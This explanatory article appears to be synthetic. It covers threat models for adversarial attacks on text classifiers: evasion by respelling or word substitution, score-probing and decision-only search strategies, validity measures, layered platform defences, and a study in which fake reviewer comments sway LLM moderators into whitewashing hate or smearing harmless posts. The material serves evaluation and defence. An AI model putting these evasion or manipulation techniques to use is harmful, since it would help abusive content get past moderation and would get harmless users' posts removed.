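# Threat models for adversarial attacks on text classifiers: what attackers know, what they have and which attackers are realistic

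## What an attack on a text classifier is and what a threat model must specify

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts to categories, such as spam and not spam, or toxic and not toxic. An adversarial attack on a text classifier is an attempt to reword or disguise a text so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and some people whose posts are removed look for ways to evade the classifiers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research field back to 2004, when its first papers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter and leave it readable.

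Researchers test classifiers by simulating such attacks, which requires assumptions about the attacker. A threat model is a statement of those assumptions. Two tests of the same classifier can give very different results just because they assume different attackers, so a reported success rate means little without the threat model.

### From a post to a score to a decision

A moderation classifier usually computes a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to belong to a banned category, and then compares the score with a threshold. OpenAI's moderation service for developers is typical. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or hate, and one overall flag. In OpenAI's sample output for a still from a war film, violence scores 0.86 and is flagged, while graphic violence scores 0.38 and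 is not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. The classifier is therefore one part of a larger moderation system, which may also include account checks and human reviewers.

In an invented example, a football forum removes any post that its classifier gives an insult score of 0.50 or more. A user writes "The referee is a foolish old turnip." The post scores 0.83 and the forum removes it. The user tries again with "The referee is a fooolish old turnip," which scores 0.41 and stays up. Any reader takes the same meaning from both versions, but the classifier learned from examples in which "foolish" was usually spelled correctly.

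The extra letter is a perturbation, a change someone makes to a text to alter the classifier's decision. The second version is an adversarial example, which is a perturbed text that the classifier gets wrong. A query is one submission of a text to see the response, and this user needed two. The result is evasion, because a banned text passed as acceptable. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out that machine-learning papers use "evasion" for any error an attacker provokes in a finished classifier, whereas in cybersecurity it means getting something malicious past a detector. They recommend keeping the word for the attacker's goal. On that usage, a user who tricks the forum into removing a rival's harmless post has made an adversarial example, but the attack is not evasion.

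The standard definition, in the form that Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give with slightly different symbols, has two conditions:

*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* the original text, *y* its correct category and *δ* the perturbation. The classifier labels *x* correctly but mislabels *x* + *δ*. The plus sign suits images, where a perturbation adds small amounts to pixel values, but for text it stands for any edit, from one extra letter to a complete rewording.

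Zhang and colleagues separately require that the change not alter the text's true category, a condition the formula omits. If the football fan had replaced the insult with praise for the referee, the low score would have been correct. A perturbed text is valid if it keeps its original meaning for human readers, which a program cannot determine by checking the classifier's output. Validity does not require the change to be small, although much of the research has assumed that it does.

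The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose classification becomes wrong, so it depends on which texts count as attacked. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide from the open-source attack library TextAttack, describes a run on 200 film reviews that a classifier had to sort into positive and negative. The classifier misjudged 43 of them before any changes, so the software attacked only the other 157. It succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%. Counting the 43 original mistakes as successes would have raised the figure to 171 out of 200, or 85.5%. The guide also reports accuracy under attack, the share of all texts that the classifier still classified correctly after the attack, which was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. Successful attacks took 32.7 queries on average.

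A gap of four points would be wider for a classifier that makes more errors on unaltered text. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked a model that classified only 74.7% of their unaltered items correctly, and they counted successes among those correctly classified items alone. Counting over all the items would have credited the attacker with about a quarter of them before any text was altered. Moderation classifiers also make many errors on ordinary text. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, on a summary measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

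### The four parts of a threat model

*Adversarial example* is an odd term to use without an adversary in mind. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes this point, and asks of any attack what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker can produce. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include practitioners at Meta and two security companies, describe threat models in machine learning through four elements:

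- The **goal** is what the attacker wants to bring about, and so decides what counts as a success.
- **Knowledge** is what the attacker knows about the target, such as the data it learned from or the kind of algorithm it uses.
- **Capabilities** are what the attacker can do: submit texts, see some form of response, perhaps tamper with the training data or practise on a stand-in.
- The **strategy** is how the attacker uses the knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal.

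In Biggio and Roli's more mathematical version, the strategy follows from the other three parts of the threat model. The attacker picks the permitted change that best serves their goal, given what they know about the classifier. This is a sensible way to define the best possible attack, but people who are angry about a deleted comment rarely choose their edits by solving an optimisation problem. A test meant to imitate them therefore has to state their strategy separately.

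The two attackers below are illustrations, but each could plausibly turn up on the same platform on the same day.

| | A user annoyed by a deleted comment | A paid spam operation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get this one comment in front of other readers with its insult intact | Keep a flow of advertisements online long enough for people to click |
| Knowledge | The published rules and the fact of the deletion | The rules, plus a record of which earlier messages got through |
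| Capabilities | One account, a few attempts by hand, sight of the decision only | Many accounts, automated posting, money for tools and a private stand-in for the classifier |
| Strategy | Respell or reword the offending part and post again | Produce many variants, try them privately, send those that pass, replace them when they stop working |

Published threat models resemble both columns. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes people who post hate speech, see only whether a message passes, and try simple tricks without knowledge of language technology. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) likewise assumes an ordinary account holder with no inside knowledge of the moderation system. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which tests models that screen messages for AI applications, distinguishes an attacker who knows only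 the public question template from one who practices privately, as in the second column, by buying access to the same commercial model and refining attacks offline. It treats the second attacker as realistic because access costs only $0.042 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).

The two attackers also have to get past different parts of the platform's defences. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' account of Facebook's defences, spammers have to behave differently from normal users, which gives the platform several chances to stop them before the wording of a post matters. Hate speech often comes from otherwise ordinary accounts, which pass those earlier checks. A test of the text classifier alone therefore covers more of the defences that the annoyed user faces than of those that the spam operation faces. If the test allows hundreds of queries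 for each text, its success rate also doesn't estimate what someone typing on a phone would achieve.

### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave open

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge with a single term. In the usual sense, a white-box attacker knows everything about the target, a black-box attacker knows nothing about its inner workings, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the official definitions of the US standards agency NIST. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Its black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to send queries.

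In practice, papers use "white-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and quoted several of their definitions. One example is an attacker who knows a classifier's architecture (its design) and its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) but has no access to the training data. Among the quoted papers, Shan and colleagues call this attacker white-box, Hui and colleagues call essentially the same attacker grey-box, and Co and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who also has the training data. NIST also calls essentially the same attacker grey-box.

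The papers in their collection also use "black-box" inconsistently. Co and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker has no surrogate dataset, meaning data with which to build a stand-in for the target, while Suya and colleagues let theirs start with ready-made models trained for the same task. Suya and colleagues also say, in a single sentence, that this attacker has no access to the target model and has access to it through its programming interface. Presumably they mean that the attacker can send queries but cannot look inside. Comparing the success rates in these two papers would therefore mean comparing attackers with very different resources.

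The confusion has continued since the review. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines white-box knowledge as architecture and parameters. *Security-First AI* (2025) adds the training data and any preprocessing, the steps that clean or convert a text before it reaches the classifier. For attacks on text, the most damaging ambiguity is probably about what feedback the attacker gets. Khan and P call their attacks black-box although their adaptive attacker can read the model's output probabilities. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), a black-box attacker sees only labels but has 50 sample texts. Suppose the football fan makes an edit that lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.62. If the fan can see scores, they know that the edit helped and can build on it. If they see only decisions, they learn only that the forum removed the post again.

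A threat model must also specify how much the attacker knows about the whole system, not just the model. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that attackers deal with whole systems, while papers usually describe knowledge of a single model. An attacker may have every parameter of the forum's classifier but not know that the forum corrects spelling first. This attacker has perfect knowledge of the model but only limited knowledge of the system, and the spelling correction may remove a carefully chosen typo before the text reaches the classifier.

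These distinctions can change which attack appears stronger. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted black-box attacks on image classifiers by how detailed the feedback is, what query access the attacker has and what data the attacker holds. This showed them which attacks shared a threat model, so they could strengthen an older method with a surrogate, which the threat model allowed, and overturn a newer paper's claim to have beaten it.

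Apruzzese and colleagues propose dropping the box terms. Researchers should instead state which components of the system the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of. They should be equally specific about access, stating whether the attacker can read a component or change it, and exactly what output the attacker receives, for example a label alone or a label with its score.

Naming the component is the more important half of the advice. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), for example, uses "zero-knowledge adversary" for someone who knows a network's entire architecture and all its parameters, but not the defence around it. Biggio and Roli add that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows at least what task the classifier performs, and can guess from that what sort of data it was trained on and which changes might affect it. The football fan knows that the forum screens for insults,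 and so knows which word to alter.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in another *SoK*, go further and sort the attacker's information into four categories: model, data, training and defence. Within a category, they rank one kind of information above another if the first is enough to work out the second. Parameters rank above scores, because anyone with the parameters can compute the scores, and scores rank above labels. An attacker who has the training data but cannot send queries can't be ranked this way against one who can send queries but has no data, so a single scale from black-box to white-box cannot order the two.

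A statement in the recommended form could give the annoyed user limited knowledge of the forum's rules, zero knowledge of the classifier's parameters, training data, threshold or any preprocessing, permission to submit posts but not to change any component, only the classifier's decision as feedback, and at most five attempts. This is longer than "black-box", but another tester could use it to repeat the experiment, or change one item and measure the difference.

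### Four uses of adversarial text

Many papers on adversarial text are written without a particular attacker in mind, and some uses of adversarial text do not require one. Chen and colleagues separate four uses. In security work, adversarial texts show what could go wrong when people try to get past a deployed classifier. In evaluation, they are used to measure how well a classifier handles inputs unlike those it learned from. They can also help explain a classifier's decision, because if changing one word reverses it, that word probably carried a lot of weight. In data augmentation, developers add perturbed texts with the correct labels to the training data to try to make the classifier more accurate or more robust.

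Only security work needs a realistic outsider, because only security work involves claims about what an outsider could do. In the other three uses, the person who perturbs the texts is trying to understand or improve a classifier they already have. Chen and colleagues argue that this person should have full access to the classifier's parameters, since there is no reason to hide them. A substitution that no spammer would think of can still expose a weakness worth repairing. Evaluation does require some realism, because typing errors and slang should resemble what users write, but those users need not be attackers.

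Chen and colleagues complain that papers mix these uses. Many claim to reveal a security problem but test their attacks on tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable, with access to scores that a real attacker would not see. The film-review example above has the same limitation as a security result, since hardly anybody needs to get a negative review past a program that labels it negative. That example used DeepWordBug, an attack that alters individual characters. When Chen and colleagues ran it against a different classifier on two collections of spam email, with only decisions visible, its success rate was at most 0.1%. On two collections of toxic posts, the stronger of its two settings reached 57.6% and 85.4%. The film-review test used a different classifier and task, so comparing these rates with its 81.5% cannot isolate the effect of hiding the scores. The comparison does show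 that 81.5% is not a sound measure of the danger DeepWordBug poses to a spam filter.

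## What the attacker wants and which changes still serve it

The attacker's goal determines which edits are useful. The football fan's extra letter kept the insult intact, while replacing "foolish" with "unwise" would have weakened it. Someone forging a message from a bank can use synonyms freely, but a visible misspelling may warn the victim. Much of the research still judges every attack by the same standard, whether the perturbation is small, fluent and hard to notice.

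### Whether the attacker needs to hide the change

That standard comes from research on images, where an attacker can add noise too faint for people to see. Readers can see every changed letter in a text, so researchers substituted limits that a program can compute. Some attacks accept an edit only if the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, stays close to the original's. Others limit perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

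Chen and colleagues ask why someone who posts hate speech would accept such limits. This person wants to get past the filter and to convey the abuse, and neither aim requires the edit to escape the reader's notice. For security research they therefore rank the attacker's goals as follows:

| Goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | Attack success rate | First |
| Keep the harmful meaning | Validity, as judged by people | First |
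| Save computation and queries | Number of queries | First |
| Keep the change small | Levenshtein distance (the number of single-character edits between the two versions) | Second |
| Keep the text fluent and grammatical | Perplexity and grammar errors | Second |

The ranking matters only when the goals conflict, as they did in the researchers' own simple rule-based attack. On a collection of toxic posts that averaged 14 words, this attack made more than 1,000 character edits per post, mostly by adding filler, while the other attacks tested made between 9 and 22. Human annotators still found the abuse intact in nearly every toxic post they checked from the rule-based attack.

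Chen and colleagues concede that spam emails and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants if they read naturally. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, go further and argue that hate speech, spam, phishing and fake news all have to affect human readers, so a perturbed text must keep its meaning and also seem natural, as if a person wrote it. In one of their examples, a fake news story got past a detector after an attack replaced real names with absurd ones that no reader would have believed.

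Much of this disagreement depends on whether the reader has to believe the text is genuine. An insult works if the reader understands it, so Chen and colleagues are right about most hate speech. A phishing email, a fake review or an invented news story works only if the reader thinks it is genuine, so Dyrmishi and colleagues are right about those. Spam can be of either kind. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, describe people who download an illegally shared PDF, know that the uploader has altered it and don't care as long as the meaning is the same. Customers looking for banned goods probably don't mind altered text either, but the recipient of a forged bank message does. A threat model for spam should therefore state whether the readers want the message.

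Human moderators give attackers only a limited reason to keep their text natural, because a moderator will remove a fluent insult just as readily as a misspelled one. Natural wording helps against moderators mainly when the harm is hard to see in the text itself, as with a fake review.

A platform may also run a program that looks for odd text. Chen and colleagues tried one that flags probable word substitutions by comparing how common the words are. On one collection of toxic posts, it flagged 86% of the successful texts from TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms to be less conspicuous to readers, but only 12% and 1% of those from the two settings of DeepWordBug, which misspells words. A spelling checker would probably flag more of DeepWordBug's texts than TextFooler's. A perplexity limit would not have stopped the rule-based attack either, since its padded toxic posts had lower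 perplexity than the originals. Requiring inconspicuous text in a test makes sense if the target system has a particular detector, and the test should then include that detector.

### How testers check that the meaning survived

Both sides of this debate require validity. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) points out that without it, attacking a review classifier would be trivial, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful".

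A change to a text can preserve its whole meaning or only its category. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) give an example of the difference in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. After trying 26 rewordings, an attack got a sentence past a propaganda classifier by changing the first word from "Despite" to "Given". This turned a concession into a reason, but the sentence still complains of "the hysteria of the left", so it still counts as propaganda. They consider it a good adversarial example with a small change in meaning.

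The right standard depends on the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues define validity separately for each task, so a toxic post must remain abusive and a leaked document must still contain the sensitive information. Someone abusing a stranger may not mind which insult gets through, but someone leaking a company's sales figures needs every digit unchanged.

Xu and colleagues argue that only people can judge whether a text has kept its category. But the wording of the question affects their answers. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes even if the few words that differ reverse the meaning. They instead ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) adds that paid raters comparing two long documents may not bother with the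 details. Its own raters judged individual word substitutions.

Many early checks were also small. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), five people labelled the altered texts about as well as the originals, and the paper concluded that the altered texts were faithful. Most of the earlier evaluations that Dyrmishi and colleagues list had no participants or fewer than ten.

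An attack may consider thousands of edits, too many for people to judge, so a program usually checks similarity during the search, but it can make mistakes too. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack changed the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But the program gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.93 out of 1, so the usual procedure would have recorded a classifier error. Morris then attacked similarity programs directly by swapping words for their opposites. These attacks succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks on classifiers, which suggests that most recorded successes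 are real classifier errors.

Przybyła and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a well-founded similarity threshold, since nobody knows how many words an attacker can swap in a news story before it loses credibility. Their benchmark, BODEGA, gives every successful attack a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning by its similarity in characters. The character factor favours small changes. If someone added 900 characters of filler to a 100-character insult, the character similarity would be 1 − 900/1,000, or 0.1, although readers would still see the insult. The score suits the misinformation tasks they designed it for, but it would make a padded hate post look like a failed attack.

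Language models might eventually make human checks cheaper. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) compares models' and people's ratings of attacked news titles, and notes that the models may have seen few such abnormal texts in training. Testers who use a model as a judge should first compare its ratings with people's on texts from the same attack.

### How often the meaning is lost

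Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these human studies, a survey of 378 adults. They altered film and business reviews with nine attacks that change whole words, and kept only the altered reviews that had fooled a classifier. In the main part of the survey, each participant labelled five altered reviews and five unrelated originals as positive or negative. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered reviews.

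The average hides large differences between attacks. For two of them, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. Both use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, and *BERT is Robust!* points out that words proposed this way can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, changing "The film was brilliant" to "The film was dreadful" produces an equally natural sentence with the opposite meaning. For four other attacks, including TextFooler at 85.9%, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the original texts.

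Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts, against 21.43% of the originals. Grammar errors did not explain the suspicion, since participants suspected 44.6% of the attacked texts in which they saw errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. Clarity predicted suspicion much better. Participants suspected 86.8% of the least clear texts but only 25.5% of the clearest. Odd word choices are apparently more likely to give an attacker away than grammar errors are. People scrolling through a feed would probably notice less than these participants, because the researchers had told the participants to expect computer-altered text.

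The study has limits for anyone testing a moderation system. It covers only English reviews of at most 50 words, and it excludes misspellings, which Dyrmishi and colleagues consider easy for people to notice and for software to reverse. They also sampled texts evenly across amounts of alteration, so an attack's unsampled output might be better or worse overall than the texts in the study.

Morris and colleagues tested validity by making an attack meet a stricter standard. They first had judges rate whether the changes made by two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, and 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors. In one film review, TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

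They then used human ratings to raise TextFooler's similarity thresholds for each swapped word and for the whole sentence, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%, with drops of 71 to 88 points.

The grammar checker contributed very little to this drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the attack's success rate rose by less than two points on every dataset. When they removed the word-similarity threshold instead, the rate returned to between 53% and 87%, which shows that the original attack was so successful because it could use loose synonyms. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers don't care about grammar, but such an attacker would gain almost nothing here if the text still had to keep its meaning.

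These results and the 85.9% that TextFooler achieved in the survey need not conflict, because the two studies applied different standards. A negative review can remain recognisably negative after losing much of its content. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey rated TextFooler's changes only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. A strict similarity threshold must also reject some good rewordings, so the drop of more than 70 points does not show that all the lost successes were invalid. People in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found a substantial number of valid word swaps by hand.

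### Why a success rate without a validity check overstates the threat

The attacker needs messages that get past the classifier and still serve the attacker's purpose, but changing the classifier's decision guarantees only that they get past. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore estimates a "real" success rate, which counts a changed decision only if readers agree that the text kept its original meaning. If an attack changes the decision on 80 of 100 posts and readers agree that 30 of those 80 kept their meaning, the ordinary success rate is 80% and the real one is 30%.

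Chen and colleagues published enough data for a rough correction of this kind. For each attack, three annotators scored each of 100 altered toxic posts from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the abusive meaning was perfectly preserved and 1 meant it was ambiguous. If the average score is 1.03, at most 51.5% of the posts can have scored 2. Multiplying that share by the reported success rate gives an upper limit on the rate of successes that fully kept the abusive meaning. In the table, each pair of success rates refers to the same two collections of toxic posts.

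| Attack | Reported success | Average validity (0 to 2) | Ceiling after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting (misspells words) | 85.4%, 57.6% | 1.03 | 44%, 30% |
| SememePSO (swaps words) | 66.9%, 51.9% | 0.69 | 23%, 18% |
| BERT-Attack (swaps words) | 56.8%, 40.4% | 0.35 | 10%, 7% |
| Rule-based attack of Chen and colleagues | 72.4%, 64.2% | 1.98 | 72%, 64% |

The ceilings are approximate because the calculation assumes the same validity in both collections and treats ambiguous posts as failures, but they still change the ranking. On the first collection, DeepWordBug appears most dangerous by 13 points, but after the correction the rule-based attack leads by at least 27. A platform that relied on the uncorrected rates would prepare for DeepWordBug first, when the rule-based attack should take priority.

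Validity also depends on the content. Every attack in the table except the rule-based one kept the meaning better in fake product reviews than in toxic posts. This is probably because one or two words are often what make a post abusive, and an attack has to change those words. A fake review is still fake if its adjectives change. A validity figure from reviews therefore can't be used for hate speech.

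Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same limits, GeneticAttack's success rate was slightly higher, at 95.0% to TextFooler's 91.1% under loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones.

### Getting harmless posts removed

A success rate can also count changes that serve opposite goals. In an untargeted attack, any change in the classifier's decision counts as a success, even one that makes a harmless post look abusive, which doesn't help someone who wants to publish abuse. Przybyła and colleagues therefore offer a targeted version of their test, which starts only from misinformation the classifier has caught and counts a success only when the decision changes to "credible".

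Some attackers, though, want to get a harmless post removed, perhaps to silence a rival or a political opponent. They usually cannot edit that person's posts, but they may still be able to influence the text the classifier processes alongside them. In BODEGA's rumour task, for instance, the classifier classifies a whole thread, so anyone who replies supplies part of its input.

An attacker can also mislead a classifier through reviewer feedback. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied moderation systems in which a language model judges a post, a human reviewer comments and the model then judges again. They left the posts unchanged and invented reviewer comments that either called a hateful post harmless, which they name whitewashing, or called a harmless post hateful, which they name smearing. Some comments only disagreed with the model, while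 others added a misleading rule, a false explanation of the post or both.

The table shows the share of posts that six models judged correctly before and after the comments that combined a misleading rule with a false explanation. The posts come from a collection that includes a lot of implicit hate speech.

| Model | Harmless posts judged correctly | Hateful posts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
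| GPT-5.1 | 76.8% → 44.9% | 75.7% → 60.5% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 66.9% → 24.0% | 86.0% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.8% → 2.0% | 93.6% → 57.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 70.6% → 15.1% | 72.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 77.6% → 21.8% | 71.9% → 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% → 2.9% | 88.2% → 0.7% |

Smearing was much more effective than whitewashing against the first four models. Claude-4.5 was about equally vulnerable to both, and Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more vulnerable to whitewashing. Gemma4-E4B would have seemed almost immune in a test that covered only evasion, although the same kind of comment made it classify most of the harmless posts as harmful.

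These figures need no correction for validity, because nobody altered the posts. They depend on the original labels, though, and people often disagree about implicit hate. The larger question is who could carry out the attack. An ordinary user cannot normally write as a reviewer, so the attacker would have to be a dishonest reviewer or someone who had taken over a reviewer's account. If a platform passed the text of user reports or appeals to the model, many more people might be able to try a similar attack. Lu and colleagues demonstrate the weakness but do not report that anyone has exploited it.

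If the platform told its model to ignore reviewers, it would lose useful feedback from honest ones. In tests on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, correct comments raised accuracy by 14.8 points on average, while false ones lowered it by 26.5. Lu and colleagues tried showing the model a correct comment before the false one. On their other dataset, this raised Gemma4-E4B's overall accuracy under attack from 47.3% to 61.5%, but the share of harmless posts it judged correctly fell from 30.4% to 24.2%.

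## What the attacker can see of the moderation system and how often they can try

An attacker has to find a change that serves their goal and gets past the system. How they search depends on what they learn from each attempt and how many attempts they get. With a private copy of the classifier, they can test many edits without posting anything. But an attacker who sees only that a comment has disappeared may not know whether its wording was the reason.

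### From full access to no feedback

The table ranks the kinds of feedback from most to least generous.

| The attacker sees | What this shows about an edit | The search it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | How strongly each word influences the result | Calculate promising edits privately |
| Scores | How far the edit raised or lowered the score | Keep each edit that lowers the score and build on it |
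| Decisions | Whether the edited text passes | Find any version that passes, then work back towards the original |
| Delayed or ambiguous consequences | Possibly something, if the text caused the consequence | Guess, wait and compare many posts |
| Nothing | Nothing | Prepare the text elsewhere and submit it once |

An attacker who can see the classifier's internals can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the classifier's error. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that repeatedly move the input in the direction that increases the error most. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so an attacker working on text uses the gradient to choose which words to replace and then tries other words in their place.

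An attacker who sees only scores can get similar information by experiment. Suppose the post "The referee is a fool and the linesman is a turnip" scores 0.90 on the football forum, where the threshold is 0.50. The attacker submits eleven versions, each with one word deleted. The score falls to 0.71 without "fool" and to 0.76 without "turnip", and stays between 0.88 and 0.91 for the rest. The attacker now knows to work on "fool" first, and can then build on any edit that lowers the score. TextFooler and many other word-by-word attacks work this way.

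Without scores, this method fails at the first step. The forum removes all eleven shortened versions, so the attacker can't tell which two of the eleven words matter.

Attackers who see only the classifier's decisions therefore start from an altered text that it accepts. *HQA-Attack* (2024) first replaces words at random until the classifier accepts the text. It then restores as many of the original words as it can without getting the text rejected, and looks for closer synonyms for the rest. In the forum example, "linesman" can stay if the post remains up when it is restored, but "fool" has to change if restoring it gets the post removed. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), an earlier attack of this type, keeps a population of accepted texts and favours those closest in meaning to the original.

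In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches when queries are scarce. They attacked BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier. They allowed about half as many queries as TextFooler normally uses, and counted every query, including those used to find a starting text. The decision-only column covers five attacks, which have the same success rate because they share the random starting procedure.

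| Texts | Average length | TextFooler's usual queries | Queries allowed | TextFooler's success | Decision-only success | Words changed by decision-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 110 | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14–31% |
| News items | 43 words | 255 | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14–39% |
| Business reviews | 152 words | 406 | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8–34% |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 733 | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4–23% |

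The attacks without scores succeeded far more often. TextFooler often ran out of queries before it found a version that passed, whereas the decision-only attacks started with one made by random replacements. They then had too few queries to repair the damage from those replacements. In a separate check that allowed twice as many queries for the short film reviews, ten volunteers recognised the original sentiment in only 63% to 70% of the altered versions, depending on the attack. Guo and colleagues give no rate for unaltered reviews, but many of the successful versions had probably lost their meaning. An attacker without scores can easily change the classifier's decision, but has more trouble keeping the meaning of the text.

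Decision-only attacks are more practical against moderation systems than attacks that need scores, because the moderation service returns its score to the platform, its customer, and the user sees only what the platform does with the post. Guo and colleagues give a different reason, that most commercial classifiers do not return scores. That is a weak argument for moderation, since OpenAI's moderation service, for one, does return them.

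### Facebook's four layers

A decision-only search still assumes that every attempt gets a clear answer and that the answer depends on the text. Neither holds on a large platform. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's system for fighting spam and other abuse, as of 2022, as a funnel with four layers:

1. **Automation** checks whether a script or bot is performing the action.
2. **Access** checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, which helps to catch fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen login credentials.
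3. **Activity** looks at behaviour, such as how fast the account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other people's accounts.
4. **Application** examines the content itself for nudity, hate speech, gun sales and other banned material.

The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. A program that submitted 110 versions of the same 20-word comment within a few minutes would first have to get past the automation layer, which, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, automatically prevents attacks based on repeated queries over a short time. An attack with a 90% success rate against the classifier might therefore never reach it. An attacker could avoid looking like a bot by typing each version by hand, but this would take far more time, and the activity layer might still flag an account that keeps posting almost the same thing.

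A blocked user typically can't tell which layer acted. The layers also share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as somewhat suspicious but doesn't block it, the activity layer may let it do less before stopping it. Once any layer classifies an action as malicious, a separate step chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the content, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait and see. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, for reasons outside the attacker's control. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because ordinary users may not know whether, when or why anything happened, or what changed.

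This can mislead an attacker in both directions. Suppose a platform has begun to limit a user's account after the user posted four versions of an insult in quick succession. A fifth version would have passed the text classifier, but it disappears because of the limit, so the user discards an edit that worked. Another version may stay up only because the platform is waiting to act, so the user mistakes a failed edit for a success. Guo and colleagues queried the models directly, so their attacks avoided both errors.

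Platforms explain some of their decisions. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, Meta notifies users when it removes their content or restricts their accounts, and lets them look up past violations. But when the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) invited comments on how Meta disables accounts, many of the more than 750 that met its terms came from users who said that they had never received an explanation or that the stated reason was wrong. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

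Some attackers may also be legally entitled to more feedback than others. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to tell users why their content is removed or demoted or their account is suspended. The exception is deceptive high-volume commercial content. The annoyed user from the first section is therefore entitled to an explanation in the EU, but the spam operation probably is not.

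### What a rejected attempt costs

Most research counts all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that an attacker on a real platform pays much more for a query that the system flags, because it can lead to a suspended account. They propose this measure of cost:

cost = *Q*total × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged

Here *Q*total is the total number of queries and *c*₀ is the small basic cost of each. *Q*flagged is the number of flagged queries and *c*flagged is the extra cost of each of those. In tests on image classifiers, the cheapest attack needed 328 queries, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. If each query costs one cent and each flagged query costs an extra dollar in replacement accounts (both prices are invented), the attack costs $3.28 for the queries and $244 for the flags.

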